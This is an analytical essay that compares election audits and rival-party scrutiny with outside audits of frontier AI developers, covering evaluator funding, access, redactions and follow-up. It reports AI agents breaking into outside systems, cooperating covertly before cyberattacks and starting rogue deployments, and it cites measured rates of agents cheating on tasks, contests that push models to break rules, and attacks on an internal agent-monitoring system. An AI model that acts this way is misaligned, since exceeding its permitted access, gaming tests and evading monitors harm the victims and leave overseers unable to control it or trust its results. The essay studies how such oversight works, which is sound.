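Jamroga and colleagues distinguish between a system that people could verify and an election that somebody did verify. Bernhard and colleagues add that enough voters and observers must check diligently, and that the authorities must act if a check fails. They also found that researchers had paid little attention to what would motivate people to check. Amanda Harlan, the Iowa auditor who often works without observers, could run a fully open audit that nobody verifies.

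One capable volunteer can use published data to reproduce the random sample and the stopping calculation for a whole state. But a statewide audit takes place wherever counties keep their ballots, and only someone in the room can see whether a clerk correctly recorded the vote marked on a paper ballot. Rival parties can supply some of these observers.

Few voters can follow the statistics, so most will still have to trust an expert, but an open audit lets them choose which one. Bill Kresse's house buyer was right to want an inspector, and a losing candidate can similarly send their own statistician to repeat the calculation instead of relying on the election office's statistician. This choice is less useful to a small local campaign that cannot afford a statistician.

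### Whether audits make voters more confident

People may not believe a result even when they have good evidence for it. Georgia's first statewide risk-limiting audit covered the 2020 presidential race. Biden's margin was only about 0.3 percentage points, which would have required a huge sample, so officials hand-counted all five million or so ballots instead. The count confirmed that Biden had won and turned up several thousand ballots that a few counties had missed. Donald Trump continued to say he had won the state, and in January 2021 he pressed its secretary of state to "find" 11,780 votes.

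Trump's supporters had one reasonable ground for caution, though he emphasised something else. Most Georgians who voted in person had used ballot-marking machines, so by Appel and Stark's standard the hand count could not fully establish what voters had chosen. No evidence has emerged that the machines changed any votes.

Research on how voters react to audits is fairly new. In early 2024, Verified Voting surveyed 800 likely voters and held eight focus groups, and described the project as among the first to focus on election audits. A 2012 experiment by Traugott and Conrad found that telling people an audit had taken place increased their trust in the results.

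In *What Effect Do Audits Have on Voter Confidence*, Jaffe and colleagues (2023) examined which features of an audit affect voters' confidence. In experiments with 2,000 Americans, how officials conducted the audit affected confidence more than what the audit found, unless the errors were very large. Officials who worry that reporting a small mistake will damage trust therefore have less reason to hide one.

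But Jaffe and colleagues found that respondents also cared about who conducted the audit, and that their reactions differed by party. Lindeman's argument is about how much people should worry about an auditor's motives when the evidence is open to checking, not how much they actually do. An election office may therefore need both a sound method and auditors the losing side finds acceptable.

Another survey experiment, *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, showed some people a graphic about a real audit and others a graphic about recycling. The audit graphics raised the share of people who were confident in the audited jurisdiction's elections, whether they explained the process, the results or both. Confidence in elections elsewhere did not rise, which is sensible because a careful count in one county is little evidence about the next.

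People answering a survey give their full attention to a message that they might ignore during a campaign. A field experiment during the 2024 presidential election sent conservative voters in Texas information about elections. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the campaign did not raise their general confidence in elections or change their beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally. The researchers contrasted this with the large positive effects of similar messages in recent survey experiments. A message about a specific audit might have done better than this general one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that survey findings will carry over to a real contest.

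Voters whose candidate lost are the hardest to convince, and the experiments provide the least evidence about them. Videos of election officials explaining their safeguards have raised trust among supporters of both parties but left the gap between the parties about as wide. Winning has a much larger effect on trust. After Trump's victory in 2024, Republican voters' confidence in the national count more than doubled, while Democrats' confidence fell by 16%.

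## Opposed interests: when rival parties can check each other

The losing side is hard to convince, but it also has the most reason to look for mistakes. Many election offices use that motive by pairing people who want different winners and letting them watch each other, rather than searching for auditors who don't care who wins.

### Two parties at one table

In states that use what the U.S. Election Assistance Commission calls "party-balancing", audits usually pair members of different parties, who review each other's work. At a typical hand count, one person reads each vote aloud while a member of the other party looks at the same ballot and can catch a deliberate misreading. Two more people, one from each party, keep separate tallies and compare them after every small stack. If the tallies differ, the team counts the stack again.

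Parties and candidates can also send observers, who watch the count without taking part. Observers need to be near the ballots to see which oval a voter filled in. The Carter Center's *Principles for Transparency and Accountability in Post-Election Audits* call for officials to accredit them and let them stand close enough to understand what is happening, but not to interfere.

Some observers can also challenge decisions. In Minnesota's 2008 U.S. Senate recount, each campaign could have a representative at the counting tables, and a state board ruled on disputed ballots. The campaigns challenged more than 6,000 ballots but later withdrew most of the challenges. A challenged ballot counted for no candidate until the dispute was over, so each side had a reason to object to valid votes for the other. Opponents are good at finding errors, but they also raise many false alarms that someone else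 has to sort through.

Observers can keep their own records too. If a campaign has a copy of the result from every polling place, it can add up the totals without relying on the election office.

This check fails if one side stays away. The Commission suggests inviting observers from both parties when party members cannot staff an audit, but says that attendance is often low. Some states use only nonpartisan election workers and forbid asking which party they support. Members of different parties also may not have opposed interests. In a Republican primary, a Democrat and a Republican at the same table may both be indifferent to which Republican wins.

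### Why rivals produce evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts studied whether a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who only want to win. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose two candidates, Rivera and Cole, dispute an election with five polling places. Each has a copy of all five tally sheets. The judge has no copies and will add up whichever sheets the candidates produce.

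| Polling place | Rivera | Cole | Who wants the judge to see the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | Rivera |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | Cole |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | Cole |
| 4 | 130 | 70 | Rivera |
| 5 | 95 | 105 | Cole |
| Total | 495 | 505 | |

Rivera produces sheets 1 and 4, and Cole produces the other three. The judge has all five and finds that Cole won by 10 votes, although each candidate held back every sheet that hurt them. Cole cannot leave out even sheet 5, which shows Cole ahead by only 10 votes, because the other four add up to a tie.

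As the economist Emir Kamenica describes the general result, all of the truth will come out if, whatever that truth is, at least one party wants it known.

If only Rivera had copies, the judge might see just sheets 1 and 4, which show Rivera winning 250 to 150. But a judge who knew there were five polling places would ask about the other three, and would assume they had gone badly for Rivera if no sheets appeared. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a judge this sceptical and well informed may not need a second party, because Rivera would gain nothing by withholding evidence. A rival is most useful when the judge does not know what evidence is missing.

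Rivera and Cole already had their evidence, but usually someone has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to motivate people to search. Its argument applies when an investigator's reward depends on the final decision, perhaps because nobody can measure how hard the investigator looked.

Imagine that an election board hears two rumours, one that officials wrongly rejected postal votes for Rivera and another that they did the same to votes for Cole. A search into either rumour has a 50% chance of finding proof. If only one rumour is proved, the board will change the result in favour of the candidate whose votes were rejected. If both are proved, they cancel out and the result stands.

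The board could hire one neutral investigator. A flat fee would give the investigator no reason to work hard, so the board offers a bonus if the search leads to a change. Suppose the investigator finds proof that helps Rivera. The bonus is now certain, but looking into Cole's complaint would carry a 50% chance of losing it. The investigator stops, and the board decides without an investigation of Cole's complaint.

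The board could instead promise a bonus to one advocate for each candidate, payable when the decision goes that candidate's way. An advocate who searches has a one-in-four chance of earning the bonus, because there is a 50% chance of finding proof and a 50% chance that the other advocate finds none. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. Both will therefore search as long as the work costs each of them less than a quarter of the bonus.

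This is an argument for using partisans even when an honest neutral person is available. But it depends on the assumption about pay, and a salaried auditor with professional pride may well look into both rumours. Also, in some economic models the decision-maker learns less from two rivals than from one, because competition can weaken each side's reason to investigate.

### When the method breaks down

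A small change to the tally-sheet example makes the check fail. Suppose a sixth polling place gave 180 votes to an independent candidate, Okafor, and 10 each to Rivera and Cole. That sheet helps neither Rivera nor Cole, so neither side produces it. If Okafor has no observers, the 180 votes are left out of the count. Rivals can check each other only where their interests are opposed on the point in dispute, and Rivera's and Cole's supporters are not opposed on whether to count votes for Okafor.

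Both sides also need access. If officials turn Rivera's observers away from polling place 4, and only Cole has that sheet, Cole will keep it hidden and appear to win by 70 votes instead of 10.

Forgery leaves the judge with two versions of the same sheet and no way to choose between them. To prevent this, witnesses from both sides often sign each sheet as soon as the count ends, so that a forger needs an opponent's signature.

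Finally, the judge has to notice when someone fails to produce evidence, and has to be willing to rule against them.

### Venezuela in 2024

Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024 tested these conditions. The country's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses sign it and receive copies. The electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won by about 52% to 43%. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and never published the results from individual polling places.

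The opposition had expected trouble and organised volunteers to collect the sheets. Officials kept its witnesses out of many polling stations, but it obtained sheets from a reported 83% of polling places and posted them online. The sheets showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with about 30%.

The opposition had an obvious stake in the result and might have left out the sheets that favored Maduro. But if the missing 17% of polling places had about 17% of the votes, giving Maduro all of those votes would still leave González ahead by about 56% to 42%. The official result could be right only if many of the published sheets were fake.

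Outside examiners found no sign that they were. A panel of United Nations experts checked a small sample of the sheets and found that they had all the security features of the originals. The panel also said that announcing a winner without publishing detailed results had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections. The Carter Center, which had observed the election at the council's invitation, said the election could not be considered democratic. It later said the sheets showed a clear win for González.

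The council could have answered the opposition by publishing its own sheets. Even the left-wing governments of Brazil and Colombia, which had been on good terms with Maduro, asked it to.

The evidence convinced several foreign governments but did not put González in office. The opposition had done what Cole did in the example, but Venezuela's supreme court was loyal to Maduro and confirmed his victory in August without publishing the tallies. González fled to Spain after a court ordered his arrest. Maduro began a new term in January 2025 and stayed in power until American forces captured him a year later, when his vice-president took over.

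### Who plays the losing candidate in an AI audit

A losing candidate has a seat to gain, a right to watch the count, and often a copy of the figures. Nobody with interests opposed to a frontier AI developer's has the equivalent of all three, though several groups have some of them.

| | What it gains from finding a fault | What access it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | The developer's customers | Internal tests and unreleased models |
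| Insurer | Fewer claims, or a higher premium | Records that the developer does not volunteer |
| Customer | A way to avoid a bad purchase or bargain for a discount | Nearly everything except the product |
| Advocacy group | Influence, donations, perhaps a court order | Internal records, unless a court forces their release |
| State attorney general | Penalties and public credit | Technical staff, and knowledge of which documents to demand |
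| Employee | A clear conscience, usually at a personal cost | Freedom to publish what they know |
| Tester using public products | Reputation, prizes and new clients | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards |

A frontier AI developer's competitors have the most skill at checking it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including some unflattering ones. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. But either company could have declined to take part, whereas a losing candidate does not need the winner's permission to attend a recount. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models for breaking Anthropic's terms of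 use, but said it would still allow safety comparisons.

A competitor could also act through an outside evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor owns them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He considers this a loophole, and it is one if readers assume such an evaluator is neutral. An openly partisan evaluator could still be useful, like a rival candidate's election observer, as long as others can check its evidence.

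Donations make it harder to tell whose interests an evaluator shares. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donors attached no conditions, and neither company paid Transluce directly. But a developer that did badly in one of Transluce's tests could cite those figures to question the result, much as a losing candidate might cite an auditor's political donations.

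Insurers and large customers can bargain for access. An insurer can refuse cover until a developer answers its questions, and after an accident it has a reason to look for false answers that would let it avoid paying. But neither insurers nor customers have much reason to tell the public what they find. A customer that finds a fault may ask for a repair or buy from someone else, which does not help other customers.

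Advocacy groups and state attorneys general are more likely to publicise a fault. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without precautions required by its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. The group had worked from published documents, so it could compare the company's statements with each other but could not examine the precautions themselves.

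Attorneys general can demand internal documents, but they generally need a reason to suspect a fault before they know what to ask for. In December 2025, dozens of them urged leading AI companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the findings without the companies' approval. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress demanded urgent action to establish what had happened (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

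Unlike these outsiders, staff know which tests went badly, but they may lose their jobs and friends by speaking, and those who own shares also lose money. The law protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, but it does not give them the incentive that a losing candidate has to expose problems.

The closest match to a rival party may be a victim. Hugging Face had its own records of the July intrusion, so it did not depend on OpenAI to tell the public. But there is a victim only after the harm, and the victim may not know that it is one, as in Anthropic's case.

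The outsiders in the table also have trouble noticing when information is being withheld. Venezuelans could see that the council was withholding tally sheets because everyone knew that each polling place had one, but nobody outside an AI developer has a list of its tests and incidents. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of the German website for months before the public did. During those months, no opponent could have asked for the missing report, because none knew there was anything to report.

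### Testing without an invitation

A tester who uses only public products does not need the developer's cooperation. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It has reports on 78 models and 17 sets of tests, which cover subjects such as help with chemical weapons and resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

One set measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The two worst were SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. Developers have a reason to dispute bad scores and advertise good ones. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes this will start a "race to the top".

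Gray Swan also pays people to act as opponents. In its public contests, participants try to get models to break their own rules, and it has paid out more than $1 million in prizes since 2024. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts), and 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. Like the bonuses for the two advocates, the prizes gave participants a reason to find faults, even though they had no dispute with any developer.

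The company has its own ties to the developers, though. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for another of its contests. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee, and OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test.

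Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The results partly support this. Google is also a client, and one of its models ranked worst for cheating. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 new safety tests, yet an Nvidia model was the worst at resisting hidden instructions, failing in 94.3% of cases when attackers had 15 tries.

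Still, outsiders cannot easily rerun the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Another company can write similar tests and compare the rankings, but if they differ, readers will have trouble telling whether the cause is the models, the questions or the testers.

Having only public access also limits what a tester can find. Kolter's co-founder Matt Fredrikson told Kahn that the models in the public contests have their safeguards on. Gray Swan sometimes tests models for developers with the safeguards off, but it does so privately, with participants who have signed confidentiality agreements. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test with safeguards off, so a tester using OpenAI's public products could not have seen the danger.

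### Faults that rivals share

Rivals who want different winners can still both prefer to avoid close scrutiny. A Republican and a Democrat who run a county's elections together, for example, may both want the public to think they do it well. AI developers have an even stronger reason not to scrutinize each other, because a scandal at one company can bring regulation or a loss of public trust for all of them, whereas in an election one candidate's loss is the other's gain.

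A competitor therefore has good reason to expose a rival's fault, but much less if it shares that fault. Anthropic would have been unwise to run advertisements about OpenAI's July breach, because its own models had also broken into outside systems. Customers are likely to learn from competition which of two products is safer, but they may not learn that both are dangerous.

Developers do not always want the same rules, however. In 2025, Anthropic supported a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while several technology trade groups opposed it. Anthropic may have thought the law was right, and it may also have liked that its rivals would have to do what it already did. But a company that supports strict rules for publishing safety plans may still not want a competitor to inspect its test records.

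Faults that the whole industry shares are more likely to be found if someone outside it has a reason to look. A government or a foundation could pay outsiders to do so, much as the Gujarat researchers paid auditors for accuracy. It might offer a reward for each serious fault that a second team confirmed, so that false alarms earned nothing. The outsiders would then gain from finding faults at any developer, but they would still need access to the models and records where the worst faults are likely to be.

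## Third-party audits of frontier AI developers: who does them and on what terms

By late 2026, several outside organisations had tested unreleased models or read internal records at frontier AI developers, most at the developers' invitation. Apollo Research (2026), one of these organisations, notes that developers who let evaluators test a model before release do so voluntarily. An AI auditor therefore has to negotiate what it can examine, for how long, and how much it can publish.

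### Who does the work, and who pays

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It gets most of its money from donations by foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Donors pledged about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, so falling out with one developer would not bankrupt it. But METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records.

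Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive people, thinks developers should pay for their evaluations. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that the field should model itself on established industries. Apollo generally charges a market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules, which resemble those in accounting, stop a developer from paying for a particular finding, but Apollo can still lose a customer by reporting an unwelcome one.

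Taxpayers fund the government institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic has agreements with both for ongoing testing and values their knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence work. Because they are publicly funded, the institutes don't depend on fees, but they have also relied on developers' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would be able to review frontier models.

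Security companies such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell model testing, and their customers include developers. Accredited certifiers are the closest equivalent to accounting firms, but they do a narrower job. In 2025 one of them, Schellman, certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for handling risk, but it does not measure how dangerous a particular model is.

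### What auditors may see and publish

In early 2026, METR piloted a broader kind of audit at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop.

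The companies had no right to approve the report, a change METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But they could remove private information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

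METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies it audits affected its work. It objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. METR stood by its conclusions. A careful scientist might also drop such claims, but METR did so partly to avoid upsetting the company it was auditing.

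Some audits examine a single system. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, another METR employee and someone from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, also successfully. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to investigate its models' intrusions into outside systems. METR is more independent than Irregular, which helped with Anthropic's first review.

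Developers' control over publication varies by agreement. When METR, Stanford and Oxford researchers studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people misuse its models, confidential material and accuracy. Most of these grounds are fairly narrow, but accuracy is broader, because a company that dislikes a finding may sincerely think it inaccurate.

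Anthropic had much more control over a review that METR published in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or blocked it entirely. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but we can't tell from it whether other companies have blocked reviews under similar terms, since the public would not normally hear of them.

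### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could confirm the slowdown. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable.

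The work began within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. By then, Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

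Anthropic, like Brundage and colleagues, argues that an AI company cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions. Evaluators can examine the confidential material and share as much of the evidence and reasoning as possible.

Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of company money is consistent with financial independence, but operational independence is harder to reconcile with staff working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic named two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a larger commercial tie to Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and bring it to business customers. Accenture therefore has some reason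 to want Claude to look safe, whatever it earns from the evaluation.

#### The critics

Evelyn Aswad, a law professor who has served on Meta's Oversight Board, was sceptical and asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges replied that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Ending that access publicly would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But that protection would be weakest in a crisis,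 when Anthropic might accept the embarrassment to keep METR quiet.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. In his view, auditors mainly need access to people, and their team should include an expert for every role on the development team. By that standard, six evaluators cannot cover a company with thousands of employees, though sitting among the staff makes it easier to find out whom to ask.

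But it also makes the auditors more likely to become friends with the people they check. Chiodo imagined auditors having Friday drinks with the staff and then struggling to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Accountants would call this a familiarity threat and rotate the auditors. METR could do the same, but it would have to train each new team.

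Embedding evaluators within a developer might also affect how the models behave. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be, although the effect was small on average. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI developer. An evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Evaluators can guard against this by running the same test under several identities, as Transluce did.

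Chiodo and Edwards also objected to Anthropic's right to redact. Chiodo thought any company reserving this right had "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because an auditor who published instructions for a cyberattack would do harm. Edwards made the more careful point that decisions about what to redact would be political and commercial, not technical. METR's next reports on Anthropic provided an example.

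### What a reader can check in a published review

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. One section covers automated research and development. If AI speeds up AI research enough, models could become dangerous faster than anyone can develop safeguards, so Anthropic has to show that this is not yet happening.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed this section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR mainly criticized the reasoning, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly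 speed up research before being able to automate it fully.

An outsider can check much of this without trusting METR, by comparing the two documents. Someone who knows about surveys can judge whether METR's objections are fair, and anyone can look for the gap in Anthropic's argument.

Readers have to trust METR about the evidence behind the argument. Anthropic's report drew on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. METR also received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where private evidence had informed its conclusions, but readers have no way to test the claims that rest on that evidence.

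METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next report in November, this time with much more access. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is meant to be reached before the danger becomes serious.

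Readers could see little of the evidence behind this important disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

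| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Internal models, their full reasoning and private information | Remove private information about themselves, or leave without announcement |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Remove anything, or block publication |
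| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Remove private information, though METR could tell readers that this had happened |

The right to disclose redactions prevents a company from passing off a censored report as complete. An auditor who sees the uncensored version can also judge whether the cuts would mislead readers. METR compared both versions of an earlier Anthropic report in this way for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Redactions may also be minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of the omissions had affected the conclusions.

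In November 2026, though, the redacted evidence was important, and hard enough to interpret that two honest experts could disagree about it. Because it was redacted, an outsider could not hire a third expert to review it.

### Ties particular to AI evaluation

#### Shares, careers and friendships

Many of the people best qualified to evaluate frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Some still own shares, which could lose value after an adverse finding. Apollo excludes these shareholders from evaluations of the companies whose shares they own. METR addresses a less direct conflict by refusing donations from developers' employees. Early employees can still fund evaluators that have no such ban, as when Anthropic staff supplied nearly a third of Transluce's revenue.

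People also move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of Britain's institute after working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience helps them understand what a developer's records mean and what might be missing. But evaluators who hope to work for a developer one day have a reason not to offend it. In accounting, American law restricts such moves by barring a firm from auditing a company for a year after one of the firm's auditors leaves to become that company's finance chief or take a similar post. Voluntary AI evaluations have no such limit unless the agreement includes one.

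The field is small, and colleagues can also be friends. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR was also working from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. If AI evaluators applied this rule strictly, some audits might lose their best people, at least until more experts come from elsewhere.

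#### Free models, and the next invitation

Developers charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. METR takes no cash from developers, but it uses a significant number of free tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens are a form of payment, especially when they support work other than evaluating their supplier. They are less worrying than a fee because METR could probably use its donations to buy tokens for public models. Publishing the value of each developer's free tokens would help readers judge how much METR depends on that developer.

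Evaluators cannot buy access to an unreleased model; the developer has to invite them. In a comment on METR's pilot report, one reader wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR's donors might also be disappointed if its access ended.

#### A stake in finding danger

METR's donors and staff also have a stake in the other direction. The organisation believes that humanity could lose control of AI and that the world needs early warnings. If it reported year after year that there was nothing to worry about, it might find it harder to raise money, and some of its staff would have to admit they had misjudged the danger. A developer could fairly call this an advocacy threat.

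An evaluator's wish to find danger and its wish to keep a developer friendly don't cancel each other out, because they affect different decisions. An evaluator's beliefs influence which dangers it studies. METR, for example, concentrates on loss of control and not on whether chatbots are addictive. The need for access has more effect on how an evaluator treats a particular company, including which unflattering details it leaves out.

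METR's findings deserve extra weight when they go against its apparent interests, as do reports from a candidate's observers that their own side lost. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although a more alarming conclusion would have suited its mission. It also criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports while relying on the company for access. These findings suggest that neither its mission nor its need for access determines METR's conclusions, though a milder bias could remain.

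### What happens after an adverse finding

An audit protects the public only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for evidence that AI companies act on such audits. It drew on 449 evaluation reports containing 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

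The researchers then picked out 211 adverse findings that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each one, the researchers searched for a public statement in which the company explicitly said it had responded to that finding with a specific, proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.

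The study found such a response in 25 of 179 cases (14%). It also found that governments made some use in policy of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The true rate of response is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A developer that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded, and so would one that announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. Developers have reasons to do either, since crediting an outsider draws attention to what their own staff missed, and describing a repair in detail can help attackers. Brundage and colleagues noted that government testers have found faults that developers fixed.

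The study also could not include reports that a developer blocked or audits that auditors quit without saying so publicly. If those contained the most embarrassing findings, the public record could make developers look more responsive than they are.

A full hand count replaces a wrong election result, but a developer can release an AI model despite an auditor's adverse finding. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal procedures for making companies respond and for checking that a repair worked. Checking repairs also matters to an auditor's credibility, because without it a company can claim to have fixed a fault and the auditor cannot contradict it.

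### Whether developers should choose their own assessors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a system in which developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. It lists three uses for these assessors: confirming a company's own tests, trying to break its safeguards by other methods, and supplying skills it lacks. A model far from any dangerous capability may need only a targeted check, while one close to a threshold might need several kinds of assessment.

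Part of the case for letting developers choose their auditors is that the work requires expertise. Someone checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon has to understand both biology and AI testing, and the Forum argues that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI lets companies that sign it go without outside evaluators if they have made reasonable efforts and still cannot secure any.

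Security is another concern, because repeating a developer's tests exactly may require trade secrets or systems that the company cannot safely share. Two incidents at METR lend this concern some support. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. It already restricts knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers who need it and has them use code names (METR, 2026).

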